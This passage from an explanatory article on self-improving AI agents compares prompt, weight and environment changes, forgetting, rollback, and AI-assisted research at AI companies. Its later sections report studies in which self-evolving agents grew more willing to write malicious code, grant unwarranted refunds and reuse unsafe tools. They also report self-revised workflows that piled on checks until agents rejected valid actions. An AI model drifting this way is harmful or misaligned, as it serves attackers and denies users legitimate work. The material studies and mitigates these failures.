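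A separate study compared prompt changes alone, weight training alone and the two combined, a comparison that SIA lacks. On questions that require a search engine, gpt-oss-120b scored 34.0% with prompt changes, 44.2% with weight training and 48.6% with both. On three sets of competition mathematics, adding prompt changes to weight training raised DeepSeek-V3.1's score from 56.3% to 60.6%, from 50.0% to 52.7% and from 38.8% to 45.1%. Prompt changes alone beat weight training alone on two of these sets but scored below the combination on all three.

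Extra computation doesn't explain this. Tripling the number of attempts per group in ordinary training raised the score by only a relative 1% on the two sets where it was tried. Changing the prompts first and training the weights afterwards, which was SIA's order, scored 4.3% lower on AIME 2025 than changing both together, a difference of only one or two of the test's 30 problems.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the prompt stores facts and rules that can be put into words, while the weights store skill in applying them. The evolved prompts contain such rules, for instance on when to use a particular theorem. Some of the rules were slightly wrong, but a person could read and correct them. The scores are consistent with this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that varied prompts just produce more varied practice.

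Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *COEVO*, tried to make the prompt changes respond to the state of the model. COEVO trains the weights for five steps, pauses, tries to improve the strategy section of the prompt, and then resumes training. It uses two measurements to decide what kind of edit to make. One is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible continuations. A choice between two equally likely words has an entropy of 0.69, and a 90–10 choice has 0.33. The other is how much attention the model's responses pay to each sentence of the strategy. COEVO compares both with their averages so far in training:

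| Variety of responses | Attention to the advice | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Add other strategies |
| Low | High | Loosen strict instructions |
| High | Low | Make the advice clearer |
| High | High | Merge overlapping advice |

The model in training writes eight possible edits to the prompt. The program tests them on the latest batch of problems, then chooses one or keeps the old prompt. In one run, the model was following the prompt closely but had become predictable, so COEVO changed "must invoke" a tool to "consider invoking" it.

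Chen and colleagues compared COEVO with training under three fixed prompts of increasing detail. The table shows the best fixed prompt for each model, with scores averaged over 12 attempts per problem. The mathematics test is AIME 2025.

| Test and model | Training with the best fixed prompt | COEVO |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 33.6% | 43.1% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-4B | 40.6% | 44.2% |
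| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-9B | 61.4% | 65.6% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.8-27B | 77.8% | 81.7% |
| Programming, Qwen3.5-4B | 28.6% | 30.4% |
| Programming, Qwen3.5-9B | 30.4% | 34.1% |

COEVO won every comparison, but most of its leads in mathematics are about one problem in 30, and the training settings list only one random seed. COEVO also made many more attempts, and the fixed-prompt runs got no extra attempts to match. With the 4B models, five training steps took 320 attempts, and testing eight edits plus the old prompt took up to 576 more.

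COEVO also has no version that changes only the prompt. The closest result is from the untrained Qwen3.5-9B, which scored between 31.9% and 49.4% in mathematics depending on its fixed prompt. The choice of prompt can thus change the score by far more than COEVO's four-point lead, so a prompt-only search would have been a useful comparison. Chen and colleagues did test a version that chose prompts by reward alone, modeled on E-SPL. With Qwen3.5-4B, it scored 41.6% and COEVO scored 44.3%, and the difference is again less than one problem.

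Their most interesting result comes from testing the trained Qwen3.5-4B models without the evolved prompt, under each of the three fixed prompts. The COEVO model scored between 43.1% and 45.3%, while the averages for the models trained with a fixed prompt ranged from 39.3% to 41.8%. Part of the benefit of changing the prompt had therefore ended up in the weights. In this respect the prompt acted more like POET's terrains, which vary the conditions for practice, than like a store of advice. The result is also mildly reassuring about the warning from SIA, since these weights didn't depend on one particular prompt, although rewriting a program is a much bigger change than rewording a prompt.

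The two methods differ in which model edits the prompt. COEVO uses the model being trained, so the editor changes during training. Zhang and colleagues tried this in E-SPL and found that a frozen copy consistently did better. Training on mathematics problems evidently doesn't make a model better at editing prompts, and may make it edit them less consistently.

### Models that help build their successors

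SIA uses one model to improve another. AI companies do this on a much larger scale when they use their current models to develop the next ones. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, according to Anthropic, its model Claude increasingly helps to develop "more advanced versions of itself".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI assistance speeds up Anthropic's work. According to Lorica's summary of the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and AI assistance accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.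 According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

If overall progress has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If computing power still contributes one, doubling the total from two to four takes three units from algorithms. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If that counts as much as their labor, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes nine times the labor. Allowing for uncertainty,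 Cotra gets a range of four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now, because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

Direct measures of the models' work show less independence than these numbers might suggest. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up a model. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's November follow-up, the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They also succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

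Whether any of this is *self*-improvement depends on what the self is. If the self is the weights, a successor is a different system. Unlike a model with a new LoRA adapter, a successor can have a new design and start from random weights, in which case the old model affects it only through the code, data and experiments the old model contributed. Training a successor also isn't self-improvement under the definition from Gao and colleagues, which requires a lasting change in the behavior of the agent that had the experience. Claude doesn't behave any differently after helping to train its successor, even though the successor is also called Claude.

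The answer changes if we count the whole research organization as the self, since it persists from one model to the next. If METR's attribution is right, this is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, which doesn't require a program that edits its own code. The people are then part of the system that improves itself, though their share of the work is shrinking.

This choice of definition makes little difference to the speed of progress. Gains can compound whenever a successor takes over the research and does it better, whether or not it counts as the same self. Anthropic could test this by having some teams keep using last year's models while others use the newest, much as Weco swapped improvers in AIDE². METR's 80% is a tentative estimate, not the result of such an experiment.

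## How the nine cases compare, and what each kind of change implies

SIA changes both an agent's scaffold and its weights, so it fits two of the three kinds of change. Several of the other systems also fit more than one.

| System | What changes | What holds the gain | Source of feedback | How long the gain lasts | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-referential hypernetworks | Nearly all weights | Weights of the surviving candidates | Scores on simulated tasks | Offspring inherit it | Selection rule, architecture, tasks |
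| SEAL | Knowledge of a passage; skill at writing self-edits | Adapter; model weights | Questions and answers written by people | The skill lasts; later edits erode the knowledge | Prompt, training method |
| MAML | Starting weights | Weights | Loss or reward on the training tasks | The starting weights last; adapted weights last only if someone saves them | Learning rule, tasks |
| Reflexion and GEPA | Notes; prompts | Text in the scaffold | Task results, often in words | Reflexion's notes end with the task; GEPA's prompts last | Model, instructions for rewriting |
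| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's program | Code | Results on coding tasks | Lasts, even after a change of model | Model, diagnosis step, tasks |
| POET | Terrains and walkers | Walkers' weights | Simulator score | Lasts, though POET discards old walkers | Walker's body, types of obstacle |
| R-Zero | Problems, Challenger and Solver | Weights of both copies | The Solver's majority vote | Later rounds can undo it | Prompts, reward formulas, filter |
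| vSFT | Adapter for each attempt | Adapter; trained hypernetwork | Written diagnoses of failures | One task, unless someone merges the adapters | Original weights; hypernetwork during use |
| SIA | Scaffold and adapter | Code and adapter | Scores and full records of attempts | Lasts | Model that does the improving |

The hypernetworks of Pedersen and colleagues are the clearest case of parameter-level change, since everything they learn is stored in the weights and their tasks never change in response to what they learn. POET and R-Zero fit two labels because their tasks change with the agent and the agent's improvement is stored in its weights.

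MAML and vSFT are harder to classify because the lasting change in both is an ability to adapt that is stored in the weights. Where the ability is stored suggests classifying it as a change to the weights, but its purpose suggests a change to the handling of tasks.

### How three surveys would classify POET and vSFT

Gao and colleagues name four parts of an agent that can change: its models, its context (prompts and memory), its tools and its architecture. Ren and colleagues name only two, the model and the scaffold. Liu and colleagues distinguish what improves from who drives the improvement. What improves can be a single output, the model, the scaffold, the environment or the improver. The feedback driving the improvement can come from people, the environment, another AI system or a feedback mechanism that itself changes.

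Applied to the two systems, their definitions give these results:

| Survey | POET | vSFT |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Models | Models, during a task; context for the stored feedback |
| Ren and colleagues | Model | Model, but only for the parts that outlast the task |
| Liu and colleagues, what improves | Environment and model | Model |
| Liu and colleagues, who drives it | Environment | Another AI system, prompted by failures in the environment |

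Only the survey by Liu and colleagues has a separate category for POET's changing terrains. Gao and colleagues put systems that build their own environments in a subdivision of "models" called "experience". They also put Reflexion there, although it never changes a model's weights. Their table marks the Darwin Gödel Machine as changing its prompt and architecture but not its tools, even though one of its first useful changes was to its file tool.

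Gao and colleagues' timing-based label is the most informative one for vSFT, because classifying by parts alone would group a temporary adapter with a permanently retrained model.

Hebbar and colleagues use a simpler scheme in the SIA paper, with one column for whether a system edits its scaffold and another for whether it edits its weights. A system can have a "yes" in both, so none falls between categories, but the scheme leaves out the environment. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* emphasizes the environment instead. Its definitions would put even R-Zero's Challenger there, because they don't count a task generator as a peer working within the same task.

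None of these schemes is simply wrong, but when maintaining an agent, it helps to ask separately where a change is stored, how long it lasts and what caused it. Where the change is stored largely determines how to undo it, while its duration and cause determine when to test the agent again.

### Three tests for a self-evolving agent

Gao and colleagues also set three conditions for calling an agent self-evolving. Its updates must depend on its own experience and address its own limitations. The updates must have a lasting effect on its behavior. And the agent must be able to explore or to start its own learning, instead of only receiving data on a schedule set by someone else.

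MAML meets the first condition in the robot experiments, where the policy learns from its own attempts. It meets the second because the starting weights persist. It fails the third because the researchers choose the tasks and decide when to train, which Gao and colleagues call "passive" learning.

vSFT meets the first condition, because each adapter responds to a failure of that particular agent. It meets the third when the agent's own model writes the diagnosis, since Gao and colleagues count reflection as self-initiated learning. With Qwen-Plus as the supervisor, the reflection is another model's. The second condition depends on how someone uses the system. An adapter that disappears after one task fails it, whereas the merged adapter that Wen and colleagues kept for later tasks passes.

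So the tests apply to a particular use of a method, not to the method itself. Gao and colleagues also describe a range rather than a strict threshold. It runs from "proto-evolution", which includes prompting with feedback, to "strong self-evolution", in which the agent diagnoses and rebuilds itself without help.

### What each kind of change implies

In the table below, "measured" means an experiment tested the point on at least one system, and "reasoned" means the point follows from how the method works. A result measured on one system may not hold for another.

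| | Change to the weights | Change to the scaffold | Change to the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and speed of improving | Under a second for a generated adapter, about six hours for one round of SEAL (measured) | $86 for GEPA on six sets of tasks, $22,000 and two weeks for the Darwin Gödel Machine (measured) | Adds the work of creating and checking tasks (reasoned); about ten days for a POET run (measured) |
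| Cost of each later task | None extra once the change is part of the model (reasoned) | Longer notes mean more text to read; ACE used about twice GEPA's input on AppWorld (measured) | None extra after training (reasoned) |
| Forgetting | Ranges from severe to slight, depending on the training (measured) | Can be severe if one prompt has to serve every task (measured) | Depends on whether old tasks stay in the mix (reasoned) |
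| Reversal | Easy for a whole adapter, hard for one lesson among many (reasoned) | Easy for one line, harder if the agent has built on it (reasoned) | Deleting a task leaves what the agent learned from it (reasoned) |
| Inspection | The numbers don't display a rule (reasoned) | Readable, but the effects can be surprising (measured) | The tasks show what the agent practiced, not what it learned (reasoned) |
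| Transfer to another model | The training has to be repeated if the models differ in layout (reasoned) | Possible but uneven, with gains of 1 to 41 points for evolved scaffolds (measured) | The tasks carry over (reasoned); one set of terminal tasks trained two models (measured) |

Ren and colleagues describe changes to the model as slower but more stable, and changes to the scaffold as faster and easier to reverse. That is a reasonable default, but the nine systems include exceptions. vSFT produces new weights almost immediately and then discards them, while the Darwin Gödel Machine takes two weeks to improve a program. In both SEAL and the Darwin Gödel Machine, testing the candidates takes up most of the time or money. The total time and money required probably depend more on the number of candidates and the time and money needed for each test than on whether the candidates are weights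 or code.

### Forgetting in the weights

SEAL lost accuracy on earlier passages within eight edits. Researchers usually measure this kind of loss as backward transfer:

$$B = \text{mean}_{k<K}\left(s_k^{\text{end}} - s_k^{\text{new}}\right)$$

K is the number of tasks, s_k^new is the score on task k just after the model has trained on it, and s_k^end is the score on the same task after the model has trained on all K. The average leaves out the last task because no later training could have made the model forget it. Suppose the invoice agent scores 80% on invoices just after learning them and 70% on receipts just after learning those. After it learns contracts, its scores fall to 60% on invoices and 66% on receipts. These are drops of 20 and 4 points, so its backward transfer is −12 points.

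In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), ordinary supervised training on one task after another gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a backward transfer (a measure of forgetting) of −13.93. When the model also trained on its own outputs for earlier tasks, the figure improved to −2.29 at a replay budget of 1% and −0.65 at 10%. Most of the forgetting therefore came from leaving earlier tasks out of the training, not from storing knowledge in weights as such.

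How much a model forgets also depends on where its training text comes from. *Retaining by Doing* (Howard Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025; not the Chen behind COEVO) compared supervised training with reinforcement learning on Llama and Qwen models. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting while performing as well or better on the new task. The paper traced the difference to training on the model's own attempts, not to other features such as the penalty for drifting from a reference model.

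The invoice agent shows why this could help. Suppose it already writes dates as year-month-day in one attempt out of ten. Reinforcement learning makes those attempts more likely, and they are otherwise typical of the model. Supervised training on someone else's documents also teaches the model their vocabulary and layout, which moves it further from where it started.

*RL's Razor* (2025) supports this explanation. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting. Reinforcement learning again forgot less, and the shift in a model's output probabilities predicted how much the model forgot. But in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the shift did not fully predict how much a model with three billion weights forgot when it learned to answer science questions. Supervised training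 taught the new task faster but damaged the internal circuits behind the model's earlier abilities more.

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) disputes how much forgetting supervised training causes. It argues that researchers often choose the settings and stopping point that give the highest score on the new task, and that pursuing the last gains can cause severe forgetting. The same happens with self-distillation, a gentler method in which the model learns from its own output distribution. This is a good objection to comparisons that tune only for the new task, but a weaker one to *RL's Razor*, which compared whole ranges of settings. The size of the gap between supervised training and reinforcement learning therefore seems more doubtful than its direction.

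A small adapter such as LoRA protects old abilities when the agent can switch it off, but less so when it stays on and keeps being trained. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), LoRA and full training both caused catastrophic forgetting. The paper also describes a model in which a lookup table with a million entries replaces part of one layer, and each token reads only 32 entries per lookup. Training this table taught the model more new facts than either method did, and lowered its scores on general questions and school mathematics much less.

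### Forgetting in prompts and programs

An agent can forget what it has learned even when its model's weights are frozen. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B, which had to learn first to use tools, then to answer questions about financial reports, and then about biology. GEPA raised accuracy on the financial questions by almost 40% during that stage, but nearly all of the gain was gone after the biology stage, the most severe forgetting of any method. ACE was slightly more stable but followed the same pattern.

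Self-distillation was the only method to end with all three scores at or above their starting levels. In this version, training pulled the model toward its own behavior from the previous stage.

This result goes against the common view that scaffold changes are the safe option, but the setup put prompts at a disadvantage. One prompt had to serve all three subjects, and GEPA revised it using only the current subject. An engineer could have saved the financial prompt and reloaded it when needed, which is much easier than restoring one skill in a retrained network. The setup also put weight training at a disadvantage, because each stage passed on the version that scored best on the current task, a practice that *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* warns against.

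Forgetting too little can also be a problem. When the researchers gave the same model facts that had changed on Wikipedia, the distillation methods did poorly at replacing outdated knowledge, and GRPO did better. Similarly, if the invoice form switches to a new date format, the agent has to stop using the old one.

Programs can deteriorate too. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) started with a workflow for simple customer-service tasks and had GPT-5.1 revise it after failures on complex ones. The revisions kept adding checks. Each check was a sensible response to some failure, but together they made the agent reject valid actions and give up on tasks it could have finished. When Yu and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 which behaviors of the original workflow to preserve, the resulting agent solved 52.8% of the simple tasks, up from 41.8% without this instruction,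 and 33.4% of the complex ones, up from 23.9%. The simple-task scores are consistent with test sets of about 14, 30 and 24 tasks, so the 11-point difference may represent only roughly eight tasks.

They also give a formula for the forgetting caused by one small training step. If the agent starts at the best point for its old tasks, the loss on those tasks rises by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^\top H g$$

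Here η is the step size, g is the slope of the new task's loss, and H is the curvature of the old tasks' loss, which measures how sensitive those tasks are to change in each direction. If a model has two weights, and the old tasks' loss has a curvature of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second, a step along the first does 100 times as much damage as an equally large step along the second. Their remedy for weights is therefore to penalize changes in proportion to each weight's importance for the old tasks. A workflow has no curvature in this sense, so the formula applies to workflows only as an analogy.

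The closest equivalent for written notes is probably scope. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) tests lessons that agents wrote after single tasks. Many of these lessons helped on similar tasks but did harm just outside that range, and broad lessons did much more harm than specific ones. A lesson such as "write dates as year-month-day" could spoil the agent's letters to customers unless it were limited to the form that required it. Many of the harmful lessons became useful once the researchers narrowed them in this way.

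### Undoing a change

An engineer can undo a single change to the weights by deleting the latest adapter or going back to a saved copy of the model. Undoing an earlier change in a series is harder. If the third of eight edits turns out to be wrong, going back to the copy saved after the second also discards the five good edits that followed, and subtracting only the third leaves later edits that the model learned on top of it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) therefore overstates the problem for a single change when it argues for storing experience in memory because continual training "lacks reliable mechanisms to roll back errors".

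Notes have a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the invoice agent notes that the first number in a date is always the month, then writes a conversion tool based on this note and mentions the rule in a summary of its experience. Deleting the note leaves the tool and the summary in place, and the agent may later write the note again from either.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between stopping a harmful action and removing its cause. The survey, which draws on 683 papers, found much work on blocking bad material before it does harm, but little evidence on repairing what an agent has derived from such material or on whether the problem returns when the agent starts learning again. So there is good reason to think that a changed scaffold file is easy to restore, but whether the consequences of the change are as easy to reverse is largely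 untested.

### Harm that arises without an attacker

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether self-improvement can unintentionally make an agent less safe. They call this "misevolution" and looked for it in changes to the model, memory, tools and workflow. Changes to the model are parameter-level, and the other three are task-level. The self-training systems they chose, including Absolute Zero, also generate or adapt their own training tasks, though the study doesn't treat the environment as a separate route.

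The table gives their main figures. RedCode-Gen, the benchmark behind two of the rows, consists of requests for malicious code.

| Route | Measure | Before | After | After, with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Safe responses, Absolute Zero with 7 billion weights | Higher than with mitigation | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Memory | Refusals on RedCode-Gen | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Unsafe responses in 40 service situations | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
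| Tools the agent wrote | Unsafe results on reuse | Not applicable | 65.5% | Not tested |
| Tools from the internet | Refusals of malicious projects, Qwen3-235B | Not applicable | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Workflow | Refusals on RedCode-Gen | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Safety fell in every model whose weights were trained on data it had generated, according to several safety benchmarks run before and after self-training. In two Absolute Zero runs of 200 steps, it declined gradually. SEAgent, which operates a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. Some of the Absolute Zero models started as base models without the usual safety training, so they had less safe behavior to begin with. The before-and-after comparison also can't show whether self-training reduces safety more than ordinary training on harmless data does.

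The first memory experiment used a coding agent with a frozen model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent repaired ordinary software for three rounds and wrote down its strategies. With these strategies in its context, it refused far fewer requests for malicious code, and successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In another quarter of cases, it neither refused nor produced the requested code. The strategies did not have to be about malicious code to have this effect. Advice on getting tasks done may have made the agent more inclined to do them.

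In the other memory experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote the past experiences themselves. A customer-service agent might see that earlier refunds had earned high ratings, then receive a complaint that didn't call for a refund. The experiment shows that seven leading models will follow a bad pattern in their memory, but not how often such patterns arise. A simulation with 100 rounds of customer contact gives some indication. The agent behaved well until it granted one unreasonable refund and got a high rating for it, and its safety had collapsed by round 60.

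The tool experiments covered two different problems. In the first experiment's 25 cases, an agent wrote a tool for a harmless task and later faced a similar task with a security risk. For example, one tool unpacked archive files, and the second archive contained a path that could overwrite system files. Across eight models, 56% to 76% of the results were unsafe. In the second experiment, agents considered adopting 371 software projects with hidden malicious code and refused at most 7.3% of them. This serious weakness is mostly a failure to recognize bad code, and a frozen agent would share it if someone asked it to install the same project.

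The workflow result is the most useful warning that a harmful change can look harmless on inspection. An optimizer called AFlow improved a workflow for short programming exercises, and the final workflow made three attempts and combined them. The combining step tended to favor the most detailed answer, which is often the most harmful one when the request is to write malware. The attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

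### Mitigations and later tests

Shao and colleagues tried several mitigations. All of them helped, but none fully solved the problem. They gave the model a short round of safety training, told the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision, and added a safety instruction to the workflow's combining step. The memory instruction presumably also makes the agent less likely to follow good advice, which they would need to measure separately. Asking agents to assess a project's safety before adopting it had the largest effect, though a high refusal rate is less impressive if the agents also refuse harmless projects.

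Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran similar memory and tool tests on 11 newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. This work isn't an independent replication, because Dongrui Liu, who led it, also took part in the first study. In the customer-service cases, ten of the models gave unsafe responses at most 10% of the time without memory and at least 90% with it. The eleventh, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave none with or without memory, so memory doesn't always have this effect. GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0% to 100% on customer service but stayed at 0% on finance.

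In the newer results, the same ten models were already unsafe 40% to 80% of the time in the sales cases without any memory, so memory accounts for only part of the problem there. The percentages are all multiples of ten, which suggests that each area had only ten cases.

A developer can't assume that a mitigation that works on one model, or for one kind of change, will work on another. A safety reminder cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate on malicious projects from 86.2% to 3.1%, but it made no difference to how often the model reused its own tools unsafely, which was 40% of cases. The same reminder lowered Doubao-seed-1.8's failure rate on malicious projects only from 88.4% to 83.0%. In the memory tests, a warning made two models behave worse in sales.

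More reassuringly, the group found that agents which modified their own configuration after taking part in Moltbook, a social site for AI agents, did not clearly become less safe.

Evidence from a different group supports the concern about tools. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes its own safety checks as small programs. On average, more than 20% of the new programs had vulnerabilities. A separate auditing agent reduced the share from 44.8% to 8.2% for programming tasks with one model, and from 15.9% to 1.9% for finance tasks with another. A language model judged which programs were vulnerable, so these figures are less certain than results from actual attacks would be. They still suggest that an independent check is worthwhile when an agent saves a tool, a step Shao and colleagues had recommended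 but not tested.

### What to test again after each change

A change to the weights can affect any behavior, so a developer has to repeat the whole set of tests, including old tasks, unrelated abilities and refusals of harmful requests. The developer also has to check the scaffold, because its prompts and error handling may compensate for habits the model no longer has. Safety declined gradually in the self-training runs, so regular tests should catch such a decline early.

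Changes to memory need a different testing schedule, because one bad experience was enough to change the customer-service agent, and a test every hundred tasks could easily come too late. A new note should be tested on the tasks it is meant for, on similar tasks where it shouldn't apply, and on harmful requests with the note in the context. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends comparing the agent with an identical one with an empty memory, which shows whether the notes as a whole are helping. It also distinguishes the reasons a note might not help: the agent may have lost it, failed to retrieve it, ignored it or followed it without benefit.

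Shao and colleagues suggest checking a tool for vulnerabilities when the agent saves it, and for safety in each new context. The second check matters because the archive tool, for example, may be safe for trusted files but not for others. A change to the workflow or control code affects every task, so it needs nearly as much testing as a change to the weights, even if it is only a few readable lines.

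When the environment changes, the developer can check the new tasks and their verifiers before the agent learns from them. Which tests to run afterward depends on whether the agent stored what it learned in its weights or its scaffold. In either case, the tests should include a fixed set of tasks that the generator can't alter, like the tests that revealed R-Zero's decline.

After replacing the model, a developer has to retest every note, prompt and tool that stays in use, because the old model's results don't show how the new one will respond to them. When a system changes both its weights and its scaffold, as SIA does, testing the final combination isn't enough to show whether the two have come to depend on each other. The developer would also have to test the new weights with the old scaffold and the old weights with the new scaffold.
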